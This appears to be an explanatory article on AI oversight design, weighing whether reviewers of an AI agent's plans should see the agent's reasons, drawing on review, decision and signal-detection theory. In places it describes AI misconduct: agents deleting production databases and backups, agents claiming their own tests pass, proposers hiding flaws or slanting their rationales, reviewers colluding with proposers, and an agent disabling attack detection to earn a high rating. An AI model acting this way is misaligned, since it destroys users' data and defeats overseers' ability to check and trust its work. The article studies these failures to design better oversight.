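# Should reviewers see an AI's reasons for its plan? Blind and informed review

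## Proposers, reviewers and what a reviewer may be shown

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or changing a database. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so the people who deploy agents often add a check before the agent acts. The proposer is the AI system that writes the plan or asks to take the action, and the reviewer is the person or other AI system that decides whether it goes ahead. The requester is the person whose goal the plan should serve. The plan consists only of the steps, and the rationale is whatever the proposer adds in favour of them, such as reasons, assurances or claims about the facts.

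The designer of such a check has to decide whether the reviewer sees the reasons for the plan. A reviewer who sees them can more easily tell what to check, but may also be persuaded to approve a bad plan. Forensic laboratories, breast-screening programmes and scientific journals have faced versions of the same choice for much longer.

### Why planning and approval go to different systems

In 2023 Eric Drexler described the open agency model as an alternative to an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent holds a goal, plans in private and then acts. In Drexler's model, people supply goals as prompts, several generative models write competing plans, and independent evaluators compare them. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, each with a schedule and a budget, and monitoring of the results informs the next revision.

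The pattern comes from human institutions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, Drexler points out that planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers pick one and operational units do limited jobs. He adds that spacecraft reach the Moon this way, although no single person understands everything. In *Role Architectures*, AI systems evaluate and explain the options, and people choose the plan. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that competing roles and restricted communication would make it hard for the systems to collude.

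He divides the roles here but says they need not be filled by systems with different competences. One large model could fill every role, and where two roles are similar, a different prompt may be enough to create the second. This arrangement takes few resources, but it also makes it easy to set up a review in name only.

Drexler asks for evaluators that are "diverse" and "independent", and most of their value depends on those qualities. If an evaluator would have approved whatever the proposer wrote, the requester learns nothing from its approval. This can happen even when the two systems never communicate, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to the summary in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), that study covered more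 than 350 models, and on one leaderboard two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

An evaluator can also fail by adopting the proposer's account. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker model, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and simply agreed with them. Song reasonably rests no claims on that pilot, but engineers do advise keeping the evaluator separate from the proposer. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) tells developers that the maker of a change should not approve it, and that the maker and approver should not share context. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026), the evaluator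 runs as a separate process outside the agent's session and uses its own tools to read the operational database, the version history and the web analytics. An evaluator inside the session could not check the agent's claim that the metrics had improved.

### What the reviewer could see

For example, a requester might tell an AI agent that a server is nearly full and ask it to free some disk space. The agent proposes to delete an old database table, adding that the data have already migrated to a new system and that it has verified the backup. The deletion is harmless if both claims are true, but it may permanently destroy the data if both are false.

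Accidents of this kind have happened. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A month earlier another agent destroyed 2.5 years of one founder's website data during a server migration, according to the monitor's entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). The backups were lost in that case too, so a reviewer would want to judge any assurance about backups correctly.

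Here is what a reviewer of the disk-space plan might have in front of it.

| Item | In the disk-space example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Delete the old table |
| The requester's own words | The message asking for more disk space |
| Tool results | The disk-usage listing, the migration script's output, the backup log |
| The reasons | The table is obsolete, the data have migrated, the backup works |
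| The private chain of thought | The text the model wrote before making its proposal, including any doubts |
| Stated confidence | "95% sure this is safe" |
| The proposer's identity | Which model it is, and whether the reviewer is the same model |
| Earlier verdicts | Another reviewer approved the plan an hour ago |

The backup log and the sentence "I have verified the backup" are easy to confuse because they concern the same fact, but they differ in provenance, meaning where a detail came from. The backup software produced the log, while the proposer wrote the sentence and could have written the same words after looking only at a line recording that the backup had started.

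The reasons an AI gives for its plan also differ from its chain of thought. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI reviewers that receive a step-by-step account of how another model reached its answer. It points out that such an account is a presentation and need not match the model's hidden reasoning or what it did.

The requester's message matters because a reviewer who sees only the plan can tell that the command deletes a table, but not whether anyone asked for the deletion.

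People use "blind" for hiding almost any row of that table. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a language-model judge, meaning a language model that grades or approves someone else's work, is blind if it lacks the material the answer had to respect. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. The judge found no error in three separate runs when it was given only the reply. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them quoted a price range per square foot, which the judge could not have learned from the reply alone.

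This usage can conflict with the other one. A reviewer that reads the migration output and the backup log and never sees the proposer's assurances would be "informed" in Kumar and colleagues' sense but blind to the rationale.

Blind review can also mean hiding who wrote the work. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) tested AI reviewers on manuscripts in a blind condition and in conditions with high-prestige or low-prestige authors. *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), from the standards organisation NISO, likewise has a category called "identity transparency". In medicine, the meaning of "blind" has been unclear for decades. A "double-blind" trial is supposed to keep two groups of people from knowing which patients receive the treatment, but *Who knew* cites a study in which 91 physicians gave 17 different answers about which groups those are, and 25 textbooks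 gave nine. The current guideline for reporting randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), calls the term ambiguous and asks authors to state who did not know.

Experimenters on AI review can also lose track of what their reviewers were shown. Song's experiment gave some reviewers only the finished work and others the original request as well. It also varied whether the reviewer started afresh or continued the conversation that had produced the work. The first version of the paper misstated whether one group had seen the request and whether another had continued the conversation. Song later corrected both labels because they did not match the experiment's code.

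Here, blind review means that the reviewer sees the proposer's plan but not the rationale for it. In informed review, the reviewer sees both. An information barrier is any rule or mechanism that stops particular information from reaching the reviewer, and a single review can have several. The claim that blind review works better is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the reviewer could and could not see.

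### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates measure how often a reviewer is wrong. The miss rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good plans that it rejects. Calculating either rate requires knowing which plans are bad, so experimenters usually plant the errors themselves.

| | 20 bad plans | 80 good plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 18 | 24 |
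| Reviewer approves | 2 | 56 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. The reviewer was right about 74 of the 100 plans, but a reviewer who approved every plan without reading it would have been right about 80.

This is the trouble with plain accuracy when bad plans are rare, and it is why many evaluators prefer a score that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

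$$J = 1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Here J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.60. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who approves everything has a miss rate of 1 and scores 0. Rejecting everything also scores 0, and random guessing scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the reviewer approves bad plans at a higher rate than good ones. J doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad plans, because each error rate is calculated from plans of one kind only.

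In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two language-model judges from their own work, on a test set where 8.3% of the responses broke a safety rule. One judge missed 24% of the violations and raised false alarms on 15% of the acceptable responses, for a J of 0.61. The other missed 43% and raised false alarms on 8%, for a J of 0.49, but its accuracy was higher, at 90% compared with 85%.

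J leaves something out, though. Compare the reviewer above with a more lenient one that rules on the same 100 plans.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans approved, of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Good plans rejected, of 80 | 24 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Strictness is how ready a reviewer is to reject a plan, good or bad. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells bad plans from good ones, regardless of strictness. These two reviewers discriminate equally well but differ greatly in strictness. The strict reviewer stops four more bad plans but also rejects sixteen more good ones, so it is the better choice if approving a bad plan does more than four times the harm of rejecting a good one. For a deletion with no backup, the harm would easily exceed that ratio. But the break-even figure here equals the ratio of good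 plans to bad ones, so it would be 99 if only one plan in 100 were bad.

Psychologists separate the two qualities with signal detection theory, which treats the reviewer as reading a noisy signal of how bad a plan looks and rejecting whatever passes a cut-off, the criterion. Someone can move the criterion to suit the payoffs without seeing any better, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for visual detection. Chen and colleagues apply the theory to AI reviewers that accept or reject. With H for the share of bad plans rejected (1 minus the miss rate) and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are

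$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Discrimination is d′ and the criterion is c. Both reviewers in the table have a d′ of about 1.81, while c is −0.38 for the strict one and +0.38 for the lenient one. The sign depends on what counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, a negative c marks someone inclined to accept it.

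J and d′ agree in this example because each reviewer's miss rate equals the other's false-alarm rate. They can disagree when a reviewer is very strict or very lenient. A reviewer with the same d′ of 1.81 who missed only 1% of bad plans would reject about 70% of good ones, and J would drop to 0.29. Because a shift in strictness alone can change J, it is safer to look at the miss rate and the false-alarm rate side by side.

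Showing a reviewer the rationale could change how well it tells correct work from incorrect work, how strict it is, or both. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, longer accounts of the proposer's checking made some AI reviewers reject more correct work, while detection of planted errors stayed near its maximum. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a similar worry about people who work with AI advice, that two designs can produce the same accuracy while one shifts how much evidence a person wants before deciding.

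### Four positions

Some designers would hide the rationale so that the reviewer has to judge the deletion without the proposer's assurance that the backup works. Others would show it alongside the plan, arguing that a reviewer who does not know what a plan is for, or what it assumes, will check it badly. Under staged disclosure, the reviewer records a verdict on limited information before seeing more. A fourth option is to show the rationale together with an opposing argument, so that the reviewer reads the cases for both deleting and keeping the table.

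## The case for blind review

A blind reviewer of the disk-space plan sees the command that deletes the table, the requester's message and the tool results, and must work out for itself whether a usable copy of the data exists. The argument for blind review is that a second judgement is useful only if it is independent of the first, that the proposer has a stake in the text it writes, and that the deletion will have the same effect whatever anyone says about it.

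The proposer has already judged the plan to be good. Song writes, "Verification is only as useful as it is independent of what produced the output." Suppose ten of 100 plans are bad and an independent reviewer misses 30% of the bad ones. Three bad plans go ahead. If the reviewer always agrees with the proposer, all ten go ahead, and each has two approvals on record.

The proposer also chooses what goes into the rationale. It could truthfully report that the migration finished but leave out that a monthly billing job still reads the old table. Its assurances can also be unreliable when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests and let each agent submit its work once it believed a request was satisfied. Hidden tests then passed for only 66–84% of the requests, depending on the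 model. The agents had mostly relied on tests they wrote themselves, which barely lowered the chance of a mistake, so a reviewer would have seen assurances such as "all my tests pass" with both good and bad work.

A line such as "I have verified the backup" should barely change a reviewer's judgment if the proposer writes it for bad plans almost as often as for good ones. In an invented example, one plan in five is bad, and the proposer writes the line for 95% of its good plans and 90% of its bad ones. By Bayes' rule, reading the line lowers the chance that the plan is bad from 20% to about 19%. If a log of a completed backup exists for 95% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones, finding that log lowers the chance from 20% to under 3%.

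The command destroys the same rows whatever reason the proposer gives, if any. The reviewer needs to know whether the new system holds the data, whether a restore would work and whether any program still reads the table, and it can check each of these directly. It also needs to know what the requester wanted, but the requester's own message is better evidence of that than the proposer's account.

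### What conformity does to the error rates

A small model puts a price on lost independence. With probability *c*, the reviewer adopts the proposer's "approve". Otherwise it judges alone, with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*. A conforming reviewer approves every bad plan and never rejects a good one, so

$$\text{miss rate} = c + (1-c)m, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = (1-c)f$$

and substituting these into the formula for J gives

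$$J = (1-c)(1-m-f)$$

Take the lenient reviewer from the earlier comparison, with *m* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1.

| Probability of conforming, *c* | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At *c* = 0.3 the reviewer approves just over half of the bad plans, and J has fallen from 0.60 to 0.42. This is easy to overlook because false alarms also fall. If 5 plans in 100 are bad, the reviewer who judges alone makes 11 errors on average and the conforming one makes 9.2. With these rates, conformity improves overall accuracy whenever fewer than one plan in eight is bad.

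Conforming also makes the reviewer worse at telling good plans from bad, in addition to making them more lenient. A reviewer who kept the original ability to tell them apart (a d′ of 1.81) but became lenient enough to miss 51% of bad plans would reject about 3% of good ones. The conforming reviewer also misses 51% of bad plans but rejects 7% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.45.

The model is deliberately crude. It uses one *c* for good and bad plans, although a proposer may argue hardest for the plans that need it, which would push the miss rate higher. More importantly, it assumes that reading the rationale does not improve the reviewer's own judgement. If it does, informed review could still be better, but at *c* = 0.3 the J of that judgement would have to rise from 0.60 to about 0.86 just to match blind review. It is therefore important to know how large *c* is, and later sections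 cover measured effects on AI judges and an estimate from breast-screening data.

### When deferring is rational

Two economics papers from 1992 showed that careful people can have good reasons to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which someone does best to follow those who went before, regardless of their own information. It gives the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at the next journal who hears of the rejection should lean towards rejecting the paper too, since no referee judges quality perfectly, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further that way.

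*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. The prior odds favour A by 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out their own tip, so they follow the prior odds and choose A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and is in the same position. Everyone eats at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

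The same arithmetic applies to a queue of reviewers who each see the earlier verdicts. Suppose plans are equally likely to be good or bad, the two kinds of error are equally bad, and each reviewer reads a plan correctly 70% of the time. The first reviewer goes by their own reading. If the second reviewer's reading disagrees with the first verdict, the two cancel and the second reviewer tosses a coin. If both approve, the third should approve even if their own reading is bad, because the two verdicts together outweigh one reading. Every later reviewer is in the same position, so their verdicts add no information. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formulas, a long queue settles on the wrong verdict about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% of a single reviewer. A majority vote of nine such reviewers who hadn't seen each other's verdicts would be wrong about 10% of the time.

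A plan with forty approvals may thus reflect the judgement of only two people. The consensus is then fragile as well as unreliable. In the model, one new piece of public evidence can be enough to break it, even if that evidence is weaker than a single reviewer's own reading. For example, a failed test restore could rightly overturn all forty approvals.

Even if the first judge is only slightly more accurate than the second, the second should always defer, so anyone relying on both verdicts has in effect received one. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate judges to go first. They also suggest withholding the first opinion from a doctor giving a second one. Banerjee finds that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

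These results support blind review less broadly than they seem to. A cascade harms people later in the queue, who lose the information that a deferring person would have revealed. With only two decision-makers, nobody comes later, and Banerjee notes that the loss disappears. So when there is one proposer and one reviewer, cascades give no reason to hide anything from a reviewer who weighs evidence correctly. A theorem discussed in the next section holds that free evidence never hurts such a reviewer. The case for blinding a lone reviewer therefore depends on the reviewer giving the rationale too much weight.

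Cascades also arise because people see earlier verdicts without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a queue in which everyone can see what their predecessors observed, where a long enough run of contrary evidence eventually corrects an error. This is a reason to hide earlier approvals and stated confidence from each reviewer in a chain but pass on evidence such as the backup log. A rationale mixes a verdict with evidence the proposer has selected.

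### Collusion

Independence would also fail if the proposer and the reviewer cooperated against the requester. Some researchers expect superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, to do this, and conclude that having them check each other is pointless. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control.

| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
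|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Only a few must take part | Many must take part |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and objectives | Histories differ and objectives conflict |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | Systems meet repeatedly and observe each other's actions | Each decision is a single move, with little to observe |
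| Shared knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | Systems lack knowledge of their strategic situation |

Drexler adds that the right-hand column describes ordinary good engineering. Designers already want several competing proposals, diverse critics, few dependencies between components, and fixed models that treat each problem afresh.

Blind review makes it harder for the proposer and reviewer to collude. In a free-text rationale, the proposer could offer to trade approvals or include a phrase that both systems would recognise. Withholding the rationale leaves less room for such messages, and giving the reviewer no memory of earlier cases makes each review a one-off interaction. Collusion is easier with only two systems, but the reviewer can stop any plot by refusing to take part.

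Closing a communication channel does not stop parties who can coordinate without one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) points out that firms collude without direct communication by watching and matching each other's moves. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* imagines superintelligent systems under human supervision that cannot strike a deal. Each knows how the others reason, so it can infer that if it decides to conspire, the others will too, and a conspiracy forms without any discussion.

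The dispute depends mostly on how similar the systems are. That inference is strongest between copies of one model and weaker between systems with different training and opposed objectives, which is why Drexler asks for diversity as well as limited communication. Hiding the rationale from a reviewer that is a copy of the proposer limits communication but falls far short of his diversity condition.

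### Errors that blinding leaves in place

Models with shared training can make the same mistakes without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. The study also had models judge other models' answers without seeing any rationale. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

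More recent results are at least as discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

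The conformity model can include mistakes that the reviewer would have made itself. Suppose a share *s* of bad plans contain such a mistake and the reviewer approves all of those plans. With *s* = 0.2 and the other values as before, an informed reviewer misses 61% of bad plans and a blind one misses 44%. Blinding removes the effect of *c* but not of *s*. Tests with planted errors may miss this problem, because the reviewer may not be inclined to make those errors itself.

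Using a different model as the reviewer can lower *s*, and Song offers some evidence that this matters more than using a fresh context. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work, in separate new sessions, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%. Moving the original model to a fresh session and withholding the request barely changed which errors it found. However, the outside model was stronger and may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

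Independence also helps little if the reviewer lacks skill. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code without knowing who had written them. Half the pieces were wrong, and each of these was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code, and no model's J exceeded 0.15. At that level, a *c* of 0.3 lowers J by less than 0.05, and the designer would gain far more by giving the reviewer better ways to check the work.

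Finally, a plan is hard to separate from the argument for it. Submitting a plan already implies that the proposer favours it, unless several competing plans arrive together, as in Drexler's open agency model. The proposer can also write the plan to persuade, for example by naming the deletion script "remove_redundant_copy", describing the step as "clean up leftovers" and adding a comment that the data have migrated. A reviewer who sees only the plan would still read these assurances.

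A designer can remove the comments, replace the step descriptions with the commands, and have a separate program list the effects, such as how many rows the plan will delete and which services read them. Names are harder to deal with, because a table called "orders_old" may really be old, or the agent may have renamed it an hour earlier. The designer may also remove a comment as persuasion when it was the only explanation of an odd but necessary step.

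## The case for showing the rationale

Suppose the disk-space plan pauses the nightly backup job, deletes the old table and then restarts the job. A careful reviewer who saw only the commands would probably reject the plan, because pausing backups just before a permanent deletion looks alarming. The proposer can explain that the backup job locks the table while it runs, so a deletion during the night would hang, and the reviewer can confirm this from the job's schedule and logs. The argument for informed review is that blinding withholds many such explanations, and that a competent reviewer can use them without believing everything else the proposer writes.

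### What a blind reviewer loses

A good rationale for the deletion might supply any of the following.

| What the rationale supplies | In the disk-space example | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal served | An import tonight needs 40 GB | Telling the proposer to wait until next week |
| Constraints known to the proposer | The hosting contract allows no larger disk | Recommending a larger disk |
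| Provenance | The table's name came from the migration script's list of replaced tables | Taking a guess for a looked-up name, or the reverse |
| Alternatives rejected, and why | Compressing the logs would free only 3 GB | Rejecting the plan in favour of compressing the logs |
| Expected side effects | The monthly sales report will fail until someone points it at the new table | Approving without warning the sales team |
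| Stated uncertainty | "I could not find out whether the finance spreadsheet reads this table" | Checking the backup and never looking at the spreadsheet |
| Pointers to evidence | Where the backup log is, and a command that restores a sample | Searching for the log, or giving up |

The reviewer can recover some of this from the requester's message and the tool results. The requester asks for disk space, even if the message leaves out the import, and the migration script's output may list the table. Rejected alternatives are harder to recover because they don't appear in the final commands. The reviewer would have to think of compressing the logs and then measure them itself, repeating the proposer's work. Without the rationale, the reviewer can see the proposer's doubts only if it can read the proposer's chain of thought.

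Withholding the rationale can increase both kinds of error. A reviewer who doesn't know about the import, the disk limit or the small saving from compression may reject a good plan because it looks drastic and a milder step seems available. A reviewer who doesn't know about the sales report or the finance spreadsheet may approve a bad plan. A later section covers experiments that measured these effects by withholding context from AI reviewers.

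### Checkable claims, authorisation and assurances

Reviewers can read the rationale without having to believe it. How much weight each line of it deserves depends on what could show that line to be false.

A checkable claim is one the reviewer can test without the proposer's help, such as "the new system holds the same 4,212,907 rows as the old table". Once the reviewer has counted the rows, it no longer matters who made the claim. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that a checker benefits from an untrusted system's messages only to the extent that it can verify them independently. Whether a claim is checkable therefore also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer without access to the database can't count the rows, so the claim is only an assurance.

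A claim about authorisation concerns what the proposer may do, for example "the requester said old tables could go". The database can't confirm such a claim, so the reviewer has to find the permission in the requester's own words or in a written policy, and should ask if it finds neither. Mistakes here are especially harmful, because a reviewer that believes the requester has accepted the loss of the table may decide that a backup doesn't matter. In the example, the requester asked only for some disk space, and whether that covers deleting a table is a matter of interpretation.

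A bare assurance, such as "I have verified the backup", "this is safe" or "95% sure", gives reviewers nothing to check. Only the proposer's past record can make it credible. For example, a stated confidence of 95% is informative if about 95% of the plans given that rating turned out well.

One sentence can mix all of these, as in "As you asked, I confirmed that the backup finished at 02:14, so this is safe." A separate program could split up such a sentence by looking up the time in the backup log, comparing "as you asked" with the requester's message, and deleting "so this is safe". That would keep most of what the table lists and remove much of the text that worries advocates of blind review, but the program would have to read the persuasive text to do it.

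### The value of free evidence

The principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947, holds that a probability should take account of all the available evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a practical reason to seek more evidence by proving that an agent who follows standard decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note.

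Write *a* for an action, *U(a)* for its payoff and *e* for the evidence. Good's result is then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\Big]$$

The left side is the best a reviewer can expect if it chooses now, and the right side is the best it can expect if it looks at the evidence first. A reviewer who has looked can still take the action that was best without the evidence every time, and do equally well on average. Switching only when the evidence favours another action can only raise that average.

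The statistician David Blackwell had already proved a broader result in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) traces the influence on AI of this theorem and two others. One source of information is at least as informative as another if someone holding the first could imitate the second by discarding detail or adding noise. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the first source serves every optimal decision-maker at least as well, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs. A textbook chapter in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that observing X and Y together is at least as informative as observing X alone. The same applies to a reviewer who sees both the plan and the rationale, because the reviewer can ignore the rationale.

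The disk-space example shows how much depends on the reviewer's skill at judging the rationale. Suppose the deletion is safe with probability 0.8. Approving it is worth +1 if it is safe and −10 if it is not, and rejecting it is worth 0. The expected value of approving is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a blind reviewer with no other evidence rejects it and gets 0.

Now let the reviewer see the rationale, which may include the line "I have verified the backup". The proposer writes this line for every safe plan and, with probability *q*, for an unsafe one. Approving whenever the line appears is worth

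$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times q \times 10 = 0.8 - 2q$$

which is positive only when *q* is below 0.4. A calibrated reviewer is one whose beliefs match the real frequencies, so it knows *q* and approves only when that pays. A credulous reviewer assumes that *q* is 0.

| *q* | Chance that the plan is safe, given the assurance | Blind | Calibrated | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
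| 0.2 | 95% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |

The calibrated reviewer never does worse than the blind one, as Good's and Blackwell's theorems imply, and it does better when *q* is low. The credulous reviewer loses 0.8 per plan on average when *q* is 0.8, yet it has a higher J than the blind reviewer. It approves every safe plan and 80% of the unsafe ones, for a J of 0.2, while the blind reviewer rejects everything and scores 0. The rationale slightly improves the credulous reviewer's discrimination but makes it far too lenient when one mistake cancels ten successes.

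Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, explain why the theorem fails to protect the credulous reviewer. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the decision-maker picks the best action for every state of belief. For a decision-maker who follows a fixed rule instead, Iqbal and Rainforth split the expected loss into the loss an ideal decision-maker would suffer on the same data and an extra loss from the rule's mistakes. That extra loss is the gap between the last two columns of the table. The paper proves that more information can increase the expected loss under some fixed rules, and concludes that whoever supplies the data can then rationally prefer to supply less informative data. So a designer who can't correct a credulous reviewer has a sound theoretical reason to blind it.

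Accurate beliefs aren't enough either. Suppose a reviewer updates perfectly but approves any plan it thinks is more likely safe than not, although these payoffs justify approval only above a probability of 10/11. It gives some plan a 40% chance of being safe, so it would reject it. True but weak evidence then moves that estimate to 60% half the time and to 20% the other half. At 60% it approves, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. At 20% it still rejects, so seeing the evidence lowers its average payoff from 0 to −1.7.

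Good's theorem has its own conditions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls its conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. One condition is that looking at the evidence doesn't affect the events that determine the payoff. That is reasonable for a reviewer deciding whether to read an existing rationale, but much less reasonable for a designer who announces that reviewers will read rationales from now on, because proposers may respond. They may test backups more carefully because they have to write about them, or they may learn to write the reassuring line regardless, which raises *q*. The theorem also assumes that using the evidence takes no resources, but reading a long rationale takes time and attention.

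The theorem also covers only how well a decision turns out by the decision-maker's own standard. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz discusses the requirement's apparent conflict with anti-discrimination demands, under which a decision should disregard an applicant's sex.

A rationale that points to evidence can help a reviewer more than one that must be taken on trust. Suppose *q* is still 0.8, where the assurance alone is worthless, but the rationale also gives the location of the backup log. Opening the log lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.1, exposes nine in ten false assurances and never casts doubt on a safe plan. The reviewer now expects 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.64, or about 0.54 after subtracting the effort of checking. A blind reviewer could look for the log too, but would have to check every plan. It would expect 0.6 minus the effort of the search, and would match the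 informed reviewer only if finding the log unaided lowered its payoff by less than about 0.06. That is unlikely, because following a pointer to the log already lowers the payoff by 0.1.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found the same difficulty in training an agent on an overseer's ratings of its actions. He argued that even an overseer smarter than the agent may not be able to rate the actions well, because the agent has access to how it produced them. In his example, an agent is supposed to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only had to look at one picture, but an overseer who sees only the result might have to compare it with every existing picture to detect the copying.

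Christiano named this the informed oversight problem, and later described the goal as figuring out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The deletion plan could have the same problem. If the proposer had renamed the table itself, it would know that the name "orders_old" means nothing, but a reviewer looking only at the command would not.

The stakes are higher in Christiano's later example of an agent that defends a network. The overseer gives a high rating whenever it sees no attack, so the agent could earn that rating by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. Even a complete record of the traffic helps little if the overseer can't interpret it.

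Christiano objects to having the overseer reject every action it does not understand. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so he argues that this policy gives up many good actions and that developers who adopt it will fall behind those who don't. The meaning of "understand" is also unclear, since the overseer can foresee only some of the consequences of any real action.

Asking the agent for an explanation helps, but it leaves two gaps. Sometimes the overseer needs a hint about why the action is bad. This need has led to proposals for debate between AI systems, which a later section covers. The agent may also have learned patterns from vast training data that no short explanation can convey. The entry *informed oversight* on the forum LessWrong discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, and notes that the overseer would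 then have to understand something about how the agent thinks.

The proposer may also have an incentive to hide problems with its plan. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines Christiano's suggestion of rewarding an agent for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. If admitting "nobody has tested a restore" gains the proposer 2 points for informativeness but loses it 5 points of approval, it scores higher by leaving the admission out. A written rationale therefore narrows the gap between proposer and reviewer mainly where the proposer has no reason to hide anything, or where the reviewer can check.

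### Why checking can be easier than finding

A reviewer less capable than the proposer can still check its work if the proposer supplies the right kind of justification. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 is the answer takes one multiplication and requires no trust in whoever supplied it. The difference is enormous for very large numbers. Anil and colleagues describe how computer scientists have generalised the notion of proof into games between a powerful but untrusted prover and a trustworthy but limited verifier.

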